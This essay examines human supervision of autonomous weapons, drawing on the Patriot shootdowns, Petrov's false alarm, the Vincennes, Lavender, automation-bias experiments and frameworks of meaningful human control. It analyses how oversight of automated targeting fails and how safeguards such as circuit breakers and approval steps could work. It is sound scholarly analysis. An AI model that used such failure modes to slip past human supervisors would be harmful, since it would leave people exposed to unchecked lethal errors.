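The simplest check is to hold fire when the software gives its label a low score. This works if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that about 90% of the objects with a score of 0.9 are labelled correctly. A commander could then choose the error rate she was willing to accept.

Calibration holds only in conditions like those in which engineers measured it. Suppose they calibrate the classifier from the earlier town example on a test set in which half the people are combatants. If it gives the people it flags a score of 0.95, that score is accurate because 95% of them are combatants. In the town, where combatants are rare, the score would still be 0.95, but only 28% of the people it flagged would be combatants. Scores can also be high for images that show no recognisable object. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, a neural network identified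 animals and other objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in images that looked to people like static or wavy lines.

Testing can encourage this overconfidence. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that language models guess partly because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. A weapons trial that counted hits but gave no credit for correctly holding fire would similarly encourage developers to build weapons that fire when uncertain.

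Another check compares each new image with the training images and rejects it if it is too different. Many such checks rely on the features a classifier has learned to tell its own categories apart. This is a problem because, as Yucen Lily Li and colleagues explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently misclassify an aeroplane if the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs. Software that has learned to tell trucks from armoured vehicles could likewise confidently label a bus as either.

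A strict check for unfamiliar inputs may reject too much, since fresh snow makes every target look unfamiliar. It may also miss a minivan full of refugees, which looks just like the minivans in the training images. Some new conditions do not appear in an image. Scharre recounts that eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the International Date Line on their first Pacific deployment. Everyone knew where the line was, but testing had not revealed what the software would do there.

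A system can also compare two sensors or two models and hold fire when they disagree. If each of two classifiers wrongly approves 5% of civilian vehicles as targets, and their errors are independent, both will approve only 0.25%. But if the second repeats half of the first one's errors, both will approve 2.5%, ten times as many. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated, even when different companies had built them. Language models are not target detectors, but developers of targeting software may also train on similar images, which could lead their systems to make the same mistakes.

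Using different sensors helps more than using different models, as long as a single cause cannot mislead all the sensors. But a single attack can fool detectors that pair ordinary and infrared images. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when one event defeats several safeguards at once. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the power supply and caused the tsunami that flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators.

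Limits on time and area end an attack even if no one has noticed an error. Scharre compares two weapons that home in on radar. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so its crew must fire it at a known or likely radar and can consider beforehand whether that radar is in a city. The Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours according to Scharre, or up to nine according to Vincent's later article. If both weapons had the same fault, the Harpy would have far more time and space to come across a wrong target, and its crew might be unable to recall it.

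These limits do not protect anyone inside them, such as children on a bus that turns onto the road after launch. A limit on area also depends on accurate navigation. If clouds disrupted the weapon's navigation, as happened to the HX-2, and it did not detect the fault, it could leave its permitted area and continue searching for targets.

### Harm done before a human can intervene

For Scharre, a weapon's *operational risk* depends on how likely it is to fail and how much harm it could do before a human corrected it or it stopped by itself. That harm depends on the weapon's explosive power, type of target, speed of attack, ammunition supply and range, and on how long a human takes to intervene.

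A faulty Harpy can hit at most one wrong target, because it destroys itself in the attack. A faulty uncrewed aircraft with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If an operator had to approve each shot, one missile might still hit a wrong target, but the operator could then refuse the rest.

Identical weapons also have identical software flaws. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make precisely the same mistake in the same way, but thousands of copies of one weapon could do so. Suppose an army has 50 identical units in action. Each makes 2 engagements an hour, 5% of the engagements are wrong, and the army finds the fault and stops every unit after 30 minutes. The expected number of wrongful engagements is

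50 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5

For a single unit it would be

1 × 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05

The difference comes from having more weapons in action, and 50 human crews with the same error rate would also average 2.5. Identical software can make the errors happen together. The 50 units make 50 engagements in the half hour, and if their errors are independent, fewer than ten will almost certainly be wrongful. If instead the software works perfectly except in a kind of weather that occurs on one day in twenty, when it misidentifies everything, the average is still 2.5, but all 50 engagements are wrongful on that one day and none are on the other nineteen.

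A fault can also become apparent sooner in a fleet than in a single unit. If errors are independent, a single unit would make a wrongful engagement about once every ten hours, and the fleet about once every twelve minutes. This allows earlier detection only if someone receives the reports and compares them. If that person could stop the fleet after 5 minutes instead of 30, the expected number of wrongful engagements would fall from 2.5 to about 0.4.

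Armies could limit the harm even before anyone finds the fault. In May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10% in minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Regulators responded with measures including "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices drop too quickly. A fleet of weapons could stop after ten attacks until a person had reviewed them, so it would make at most ten wrongful attacks even in the bad weather. The fleet would also stop after ten correct attacks, perhaps in the middle of a battle. Scharre compares a human who approves each attack to a circuit breaker, because that person can prevent one failure from leading to many.

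### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system, which defends against aircraft and missiles, shows how an error can get past several safeguards. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, the screen at a Patriot battery showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight towards the battery's crew. The Tornado had met the computer's criteria for such missiles, which covered models from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq.

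The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Tornado's equipment for answering had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked one of the identification codes coalition aircraft were using. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew did not have a wider view of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

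A human had approved the shot, and the crew had followed their rules. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. More time might therefore have saved the airmen even without better human judgement.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that batteries could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air and missile defence, explains how this safeguard failed on 2 April. Radar interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare to fire. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired at once, and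 the interceptor killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley says the interceptor's own seeker found the jet while searching for the nonexistent missile, which Scharre treats as possible but unproven.

These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war. The other nine were against real ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile. The 60 or so Patriot units deployed may together have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 errors in a million encounters.

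The Defense Science Board also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The forces could not reliably match tracks from different sensors, so a battery could be "very much alone". If it never received the other sensors' data, it could not detect an error by comparing that data with its own.

Scharre concludes that people failed to prevent the shootdowns but stopped them from becoming mass fratricide. A Patriot cannot detect that it has hit a friendly aircraft, so one that nobody could halt might have kept firing. This is plausible for the error that destroyed the Tornado, because other aircraft could have met the same broad criteria and failed to answer the query. It is less plausible for the F/A-18, since even Scharre thinks that error was unlikely to recur. The Tornado case also weakens his contrast between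 humans, who vary, and machines, which are identical. Patriot training taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, so many might have made the same mistake.

### Petrov and the false missile warning

The best-known example of a human detecting a machine's error involves the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. On 26 September 1983 he was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles (some accounts say four). Soviet doctrine required him to report an attack to his superiors, but he reported a malfunction instead. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

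Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* describes the background knowledge Stanislav Petrov drew on. His training had taught him that an American first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, to destroy the Soviet Union's means of striking back. The warning system was also new to combat duty. But Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month and the country was expecting retaliation, which suggested an attack.

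None of this was in the satellite data. Engineers could have programmed the system to flag any attack with fewer than 50 missiles as doubtful, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand, and an enemy who learned of it could have attacked with 49. Petrov, however, could decide during the alarm which parts of his knowledge mattered.

Petrov's case shows that a person can use background knowledge to reject a false alarm, but a single case can't show how often people would do so. An officer who got such decisions right only half the time would have had an even chance of doing what Petrov did. An officer who dismissed every warning would also have been right that night, but he would have dismissed a real attack too. To estimate how reliable people are, researchers would need records of many true and false alarms and of what the officers decided each time.

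Scharre also says it is unclear how Petrov's superiors would have treated a report of an attack, so they might have recognised the error themselves. The Patriot crew had to decide in about a minute, with little outside information, and had been trained to trust the system. Neither Petrov's success nor the crew's failure shows how often people catch errors.

### Holding fire when uncertain

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a machine does not need Petrov's knowledge to be as cautious as he was, because engineers can make it hold fire when it is uncertain. Devitt argues that designers should make a system act differently depending on how certain it is. She imagines a drone that normally identifies targets using its own cameras, a human operator and outside intelligence. If it loses communications, its cameras alone may not justify an attack, and it may have to withdraw.

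Existing weapons combine automatic safeguards with human approval. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, often near air bases. It automatically creates a no-fire zone around friendly aircraft, but a human must still verify each target. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, recommended that the Geneva talks focus on preventing mistaken engagements through a safety net of good practices, rather than on human control as such.

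A rule against firing at doubtful targets works only if the system detects that a target is doubtful. The Tornado met all the criteria for being classified as an anti-radiation missile, so such a rule might not have saved it.

In missile defence, holding fire can also cost lives. Suppose there is a probability *p* that an approaching object is a missile, and otherwise it is a friendly or civilian aircraft. If it is a missile and the defenders hold fire, *M* people die. If it is an aircraft and they fire, *W* people die. Firing leads to fewer expected deaths when

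p × M > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as p > W / (W + M).

If the missile would kill 20 soldiers and the aircraft has a crew of two, firing reduces the expected deaths once *p*, the probability that the target is a missile, is above 9%. If the aircraft could be an airliner with 200 people, *p* must be above 91%. The right threshold depends on what else might be in the sky, and someone has to set it before the missile arrives. The law may demand more certainty than this calculation does when civilians are at risk.

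After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this to be practical, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, though luckily no more missiles came.

A short pause would have smaller drawbacks. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a proposal by an American advocacy group, asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover time-critical defences. Five seconds may be too short to detect many errors, since the Patriot crew had about a minute.

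Armies also have to decide what a weapon should do if it loses contact with its supervisor. Scharre describes three designs for uncrewed vehicles. A *fail-safe* vehicle attacks only targets humans have already approved and defends itself without lethal force. A *fail-dangerous* vehicle follows the same rule for attacks but may use limited lethal force in self-defence. A *fail-deadly* vehicle may also attack new targets it finds on its own. An enemy can stop a fail-safe vehicle from attacking new targets by jamming its communications, which gives armies a military reason to choose a more dangerous design.

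For a munition that searches for armoured vehicles on a road, holding fire is usually less dangerous than in missile defence, because the army can look for the same vehicle again the next day. The munition still has to come down somewhere, though. The F-15E crew found an empty field, but a munition that runs out of fuel over a town needs a way to disarm itself before it falls.

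## Whether human supervisors catch machine errors

An army can ask a human supervisor to catch the errors that a weapon cannot reliably catch itself. All three arguments for supervision assume that the supervisor can understand what the weapon is doing, judge it and intervene. A supervisor who can't tell that the weapon has chosen the wrong target won't stop the attack, has little basis for a moral judgement, and can't fairly be blamed.

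In the earlier town example, a "95% accurate" classifier flagged 68 people, of whom 19 were combatants and 49 were civilians. Suppose a supervisor must now approve each attack. The table shows the expected results for three supervisors, using invented rejection rates.

| Supervisor | Civilians attacked | Combatants attacked | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 49 | 19 | 72% |
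| Rejects 60% of wrong targets and 10% of right ones | about 20 | about 17 | 53% |
| Rejects 95% of wrong targets and 10% of right ones | 2 to 3 | about 17 | 13% |

The second supervisor saves about 29 civilians, but more than half of the people he approves for attack are still civilians. Even a 60% rejection rate may be hard to achieve. The software classified these 49 civilians as combatants, perhaps because they were carrying long tools, and a supervisor watching the same video may make the same mistake.

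### Why supervisors miss errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. It can lead a supervisor to approve a strike on a farmer because the software labelled him a combatant (an error of commission), or to overlook a child because the software did not mark her (an error of omission). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a weapon's software may therefore make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain.

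Attention also fades when people watch for something that rarely happens. If a machine misidentifies one target in 500, its supervisor may work for days without seeing a mistake, and checking begins to seem pointless. Tired people may also misjudge their own performance. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms. Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve their performance when they were alert, but with its help their detection did not decline as they tired.

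A supervisor may also have too little time to catch an error. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a fighter pilot who supervises several armed drones while flying her own aircraft. If the drones' software gave her a list of targets, she might not notice in the rush that one was a civilian aircraft. On the ground, one supervisor would need almost six hours to spend five minutes on each of the 68 people in the town, but 23 minutes to spend 20 seconds on each.

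Extra time helps only if the supervisor can use it to learn something. Petrov knew what a real American first strike would probably look like, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no wider view of the air traffic. A supervisor who sees only an image and the machine's label for it can catch obvious mistakes, but may be unable to find out that the man with the long tool is a farmer in his own field.

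### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most trials they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

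Participants changed their answers in 23% of the trials with advice. When the advice came from the AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the least background changed 20% of their answers, those in the middle up to 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak in the middle to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

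These figures measure automation bias imperfectly because they include changes from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to follow advice from a well-tested system.

Kahn and her colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time the researchers looked only at the easier trials, where participants could check the aircraft's visible features against a guide, and counted only cases where someone switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were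 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task, knowledge of AI and trust in it.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but the description made almost no difference to the civilians.

This is the best evidence here that military supervisors may resist bad advice, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. The cadets also got 77% of practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. None of the cadets was tired after a long shift or in danger, and the experiment did not measure errors of omission.

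Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, obtained much worse results from civilians. They ran a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

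When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second, although the robot had introduced itself as fallible. Their accuracy in these trials was 54% and 41%, compared with 72% and 65% for their initial answers. Participants were less likely to reverse an answer if they had first identified the target as civilian, so they seem to have taken the simulated killing seriously.

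Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military targeting. Participants also had only a fading memory to check the advice against, and nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, so they could not learn that the advice was worthless. The West Point cadets could look at the aircraft again, which may partly explain why they resisted wrong advice better, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

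Experts can be misled by a machine's errors even when they can check the evidence themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of the least experienced from 80% to 20%. The AI was simulated, so we can't apply these figures directly to hospitals, let alone to weapons.

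### Whether humans and machines do better together

Advice can also correct human mistakes, so a fair test of supervision must count both gains and losses. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

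Human-AI combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the humans or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When humans were better than the AI, the combinations did better than both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, they did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from one earlier experiment illustrate this. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A human is therefore most likely to improve a weapon's decisions where humans are better than the machine.

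The results varied widely between experiments, and the participants included students and online workers as well as doctors. The analysis also measured overall performance, whereas in war some errors are much worse than others. A supervisor who blocks two lawful attacks for every unlawful one makes the combined system less accurate, but each unlawful attack he blocks may save a family, and the army can often attack the lawful targets later.

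Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, argues that if a weapon works better without a human in the loop, keeping one there will be very hard to justify on safety grounds. That is right if "better" takes account of who gets hurt and if the tests of the weapon resemble the battlefield.

### The *Vincennes*

Supervisors can also err by disregarding correct information from a machine. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Crew members mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards the ship, although the ship's Aegis combat system recorded the plane climbing. The captain, who had only minutes to decide, ordered the crew to fire.

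Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. They treat this as *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to prefer one's own judgement to that of a more reliable algorithm. However, the crew may never have deliberately decided to distrust the system. Aegis displayed altitude as a number on a small screen, so the operators had to compare successive readings to see that the aircraft was climbing. People who expected an attack could easily misread or misreport those numbers. This fits Arkin's idea of "scenario fulfilment" better than algorithm aversion.

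The crew already had the crucial fact, that the airliner was climbing, so more data would not necessarily have saved it. A display that made the climb obvious might have helped, as might an officer whose only job was to look for evidence against an attack.

### Lavender

The Israeli military has used a system called Lavender to help find suspected fighters in Gaza. Lavender only recommends targets, but the officers who check its recommendations have much the same job as someone supervising an autonomous weapon. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that these officers often did little checking. He based his account on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One of them said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

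*Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites this report as an example of people who are formally part of a decision but do not really oversee it, because they neither examined nor understood why the system classified someone as a target.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently to make sure an attack would comply with international law and the military's own rules.

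Outsiders can't settle the dispute because no approval logs are public. They would need to know how common the 20-second checks were, whether other staff had already examined the same targets, and how many people on the list were civilians. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, think it was probably wrong to say that operators had only seconds to decide. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. The two accounts are compatible, since an officer may spend 20 seconds on a decision even if nobody rushes him, especially if his commanders have already accepted a high risk of error.

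If the officer's account is accurate, the content of the check was as much of a problem as its brevity. Confirming that a target was a man could reveal that the system had picked a woman by mistake, but not that it had picked a male civilian, even if the officer had spent another five minutes on it.

### How an interface can narrow moral judgement

Davidovic explains how ordinary testing can weaken human supervision. She imagines software that recognises targets better than people do, but that its operators wrongly distrust whenever a target is beside something that looks like a school bus. When the developers remove the misleading detail from the screen, the operators accept more of the software's correct recommendations and the test results improve. But they improve because the change makes it easier for operators to agree with the machine, and the same change might hide a real school bus.

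Elke Schwarz argues in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* that weapons affect their users' aims and judgement, and so are not neutral tools. Supervisors see the battlefield through the interface of a system that has already sorted it into categories, and this affects which choices they consider.

Schwarz thinks that people working with fast automated systems tend to rely on quick, automatic reasoning, which overlooks doubts and missing evidence. The systems can also represent only what their designers have turned into data. Chairs and cats are easier to turn into data than enmity between people, which may determine whether someone is a threat. A soldier who receives a suspicious order may know his commander's prejudices and challenge the order, but he usually can't tell what biases shaped a machine's recommendation. A system built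 for speed also prompts people to act and leaves them little time to deliberate.

One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army project for ground vehicles, which gives the human operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from. Because he is choosing from a list of possible targets, the operator may think carefully about which one to attack without ever asking whether he should attack at all.

Schwarz also fears that soldiers will lose their capacity for moral judgement if they rarely have to use it. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* provides some evidence of a similar effect in a simpler task. People who had classified images with a biased AI went on making its errors after the researchers took it away. The task did not involve moral decisions, but the result suggests that switching off a machine may not immediately restore its user's independent judgement.

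She doubts that anyone can have morally meaningful control over AI-enabled weapons. Her argument doesn't establish this, because maps and radio reports also leave things out, and officers have made moral decisions with them for generations. Designers could also build an interface that shows nearby civilians, offers "do not attack" as a normal choice, and lets the supervisor watch the original video. She does show that designers influence moral decisions when they choose what appears on the screen.

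### Conditions under which supervision helps

In an article on the ICRC's blog, *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Schwarz lists conditions that others have proposed for meaningful control. They include predictable, reliable and transparent technology, the ability to intervene in time, and the information and accountability that the organisation Article 36 asked for in 2013. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds organisational conditions. Supervisors must know that they may overrule the machine, practise on cases where it is wrong, and be able to refuse without harming their careers.

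To give supervisors enough time, an army has to limit how many targets each of them handles. It could assign more people to the 68 cases in the town, or restrict the weapon to an area where it will flag fewer civilians. If it asked one officer to work faster instead, that officer would again have only 20 seconds to check each case.

A supervisor also needs a source of information that doesn't share the machine's errors, such as a second camera at a different angle or a patrol that can see the street. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing it only on request. But their participants gave an answer before the robot disagreed, and most still changed it. Deciding first is therefore unlikely to be enough unless the supervisor also has evidence to go back to.

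Adding an explanation or a confidence score to each recommendation may not help much either. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither significantly changed how well humans and AI performed together. Training people on known errors is more promising. The cadets' results are consistent with such training being useful, but nobody has yet shown that it works in combat.

Supervisors must be free to refuse attacks in practice. An officer who must approve a certain number of targets each day, or explain every refusal but no approval, will soon learn that his commanders want him to approve. Even a supervisor who can refuse without being punished may let too many attacks through if the weapon attacks whenever he fails to respond, so in most cases silence should count as a refusal.

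An army can test whether supervisors catch machine errors by inserting false targets into exercises in which no real weapon fires. It should run these tests at the pace it expects in war, including at the end of long shifts, and record how many correct targets supervisors reject as well as how many wrong ones. If they caught only 60% of the wrong targets in conditions like those in the town, most of the people they approved for attack would be civilians, and the army should not use the weapon there.

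## What kind of supervision each argument requires

A supervisor who passed such a test would satisfy the argument from machine error, but perhaps not the other two. He might catch 95% of wrong targets by comparing two video feeds without ever considering whether the people in them should die. The army might also have left it unclear who is responsible for the errors he missed. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that nobody can act on a policy calling for human control of military AI until it distinguishes the ways of exercising that control. Davidovic thinks that people should decide what purpose a human should serve before they decide where to put one.

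### Where each purpose puts the human

If the purpose is safety, no role for the human is right in principle, and Davidovic would choose whichever role tests show works best. The human might make the final decision, watch the machine, or control only when and where the army uses it.

The argument from responsibility leaves more freedom in choosing who supervises. An army can follow its existing chain of responsibility, or even choose someone arbitrarily, as long as it is clear who is responsible. But that person must know enough to form a justified belief about what the weapon will do. Otherwise they could never justifiably use it, and on some accounts their ignorance would excuse them when it went wrong. Software that reconstructs why a weapon labelled a bus as an armoured vehicle can help investigators, but they still need a human to hold responsible.

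The argument from dignity has the strictest requirement about where in the process the human must be. On most accounts, Davidovic writes, it requires a human as the final link before the attack, someone who is in a meaningful sense the "proximate cause" of the death.

Each argument requires the supervisor to have different information. Someone who supervises to catch errors may only need to know how the system commonly fails and when not to trust it. An officer who will answer for using the weapon in a new country should also know what kind of images its developers trained it on. Someone deciding whether a person should die needs to know about that person.

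Davidovic lists two further purposes for supervision. One is to let the people affected by a decision understand and challenge it, which is hardly possible during an attack. The other is to maintain trust in an institution, and the appearance of control may be enough for that. An army that installs a supervisor mainly to reassure the public may therefore succeed without providing the supervision that any of the three arguments requires.

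### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account of meaningful human control, and it does not require a human to be involved at the last moment. The account starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

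*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose the officers who planned an attack would not want to hit a building with children inside. The weapon tracks this reason only if it would detect any children inside, not report children when there were none, and change its behaviour accordingly.

A system can have a good record even if it relies on the wrong features. In one experiment, a classifier learned to distinguish photographs of wolves and huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well because most of the wolves stood in snow, but it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. Similarly, a weapon that recognised armoured vehicles by the mud around them could be reliable until it mistook a bus on a muddy road for an armoured vehicle.

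*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and can also understand that people may rightly blame them for those effects. Suppose the programmers know that their software confuses buses with troop carriers but consider this the commander's problem, while the commander accepts responsibility but has never heard of the fault. Tracing fails because no single person understands both the fault and their own responsibility for its effects.

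A commander can be responsible for an attack even if she can no longer stop it when it happens. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we trace her responsibility back to her decision to drink before driving.

Tracing therefore answers the argument from responsibility, and tracking addresses much of the argument from error, but together they answer less of the argument from moral judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject Asaro's view that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens, and they do not require the machine to have a general capacity for moral understanding. A weapon could meet both conditions and still kill a soldier whom no human had considered.

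A weapon could also meet the tracking and tracing conditions while doing something terrible. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon tracks her reasons and its effects trace back to her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, because they regard control as necessary but not sufficient for the good use of a weapon. The case still satisfies the argument from responsibility, which requires only that a court would know whom to try.

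### Five levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles for the human from the three arguments. They want humans to keep all three roles with every weapon, but do not think this requires the same level of control in every case. They adapt a scale by Noel Sharkey, on which level 1 gives the human the most control.

| Level | Who selects the target | Who starts the attack |
|---|---|---|
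| 1 | A human | A human |
| 2 | A human, from targets that a program suggests | A human |
| 3 | A program | The program, once a human approves |
| 4 | A program | The program, while a human watches and can stop it |
| 5 | A program, using goals that humans set beforehand | The program, with no further human involvement |

A human is in the loop at levels 1 to 3, on the loop at level 4 and out of the loop at level 5. States would choose a level by applying if-then rules about the mission (such as whether the weapon is defensive and whether it targets people), the place (such as whether civilians or hostile autonomous weapons are present) and the system (such as whether it learns, loiters or operates in a swarm). For example, one rule might require human supervision at level 4 if a weapon only defends against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting.

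Where states have not agreed on such a rule, level 1 or 2 would apply by default. Amoroso and Tamburrini would consider level 3 for targets that humans have already chosen during planning, since the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. They would also consider level 3 for attacks on people in places without civilians, such as the high seas, because a human could still check whether anyone had surrendered. They exclude level 5 unless the limits on time and area are so tight that a human has in effect chosen the target.

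That exception shows that the levels depend on how precisely humans define a mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini count it as level 1 when an officer fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They treat the British Brimstone missile differently when it searches a designated area for vehicles, because it then selects its own targets. An earlier version could work only in this way, which the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow. In 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a modification that let a person select the target with a laser.

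The default is cautious because nobody can yet predict how these weapons will behave in every setting. But a formal level doesn't measure how much thought goes into a decision. Level 2 ranks above level 3, yet an operator who picks from a list of suggested targets may never ask whether to attack at all, as Schwarz warned about ATLAS. And where a machine makes fewer mistakes than people, a default of high control could lead to more deaths until states agreed on an exception.

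### Control at the planning stage

The Netherlands took a more permissive position. Its official advisers had defined an autonomous weapon as one that, after humans decide to use it, attacks targets matching preset features and can no longer be stopped. In 2016 the Dutch government replied that humans still have a place in the "wider loop" of such a weapon, because they program the target's features and decide whether to launch. The government explained that people choose the target and the weapon, plan the attack and estimate the collateral damage before launch, and assess the effects after the attack.

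The Dutch government distinguished these weapons from "fully autonomous" ones outside human control, which it rejected. The green party GroenLinks objected that a human should at least be on the loop. In December 2021 the government's advisers called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and better regulation of semi-autonomous ones.

The lawyer Mark Roorda defended a similar position in 2016, arguing that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can be distant in time and space, but doubt that the existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider, including whether the weapon can operate lawfully in the place where it would be used, whether her staff could deactivate it at once, and whether the enemy could take it over. A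 general who signs the order without being able to judge these things does not satisfy the tracing condition.

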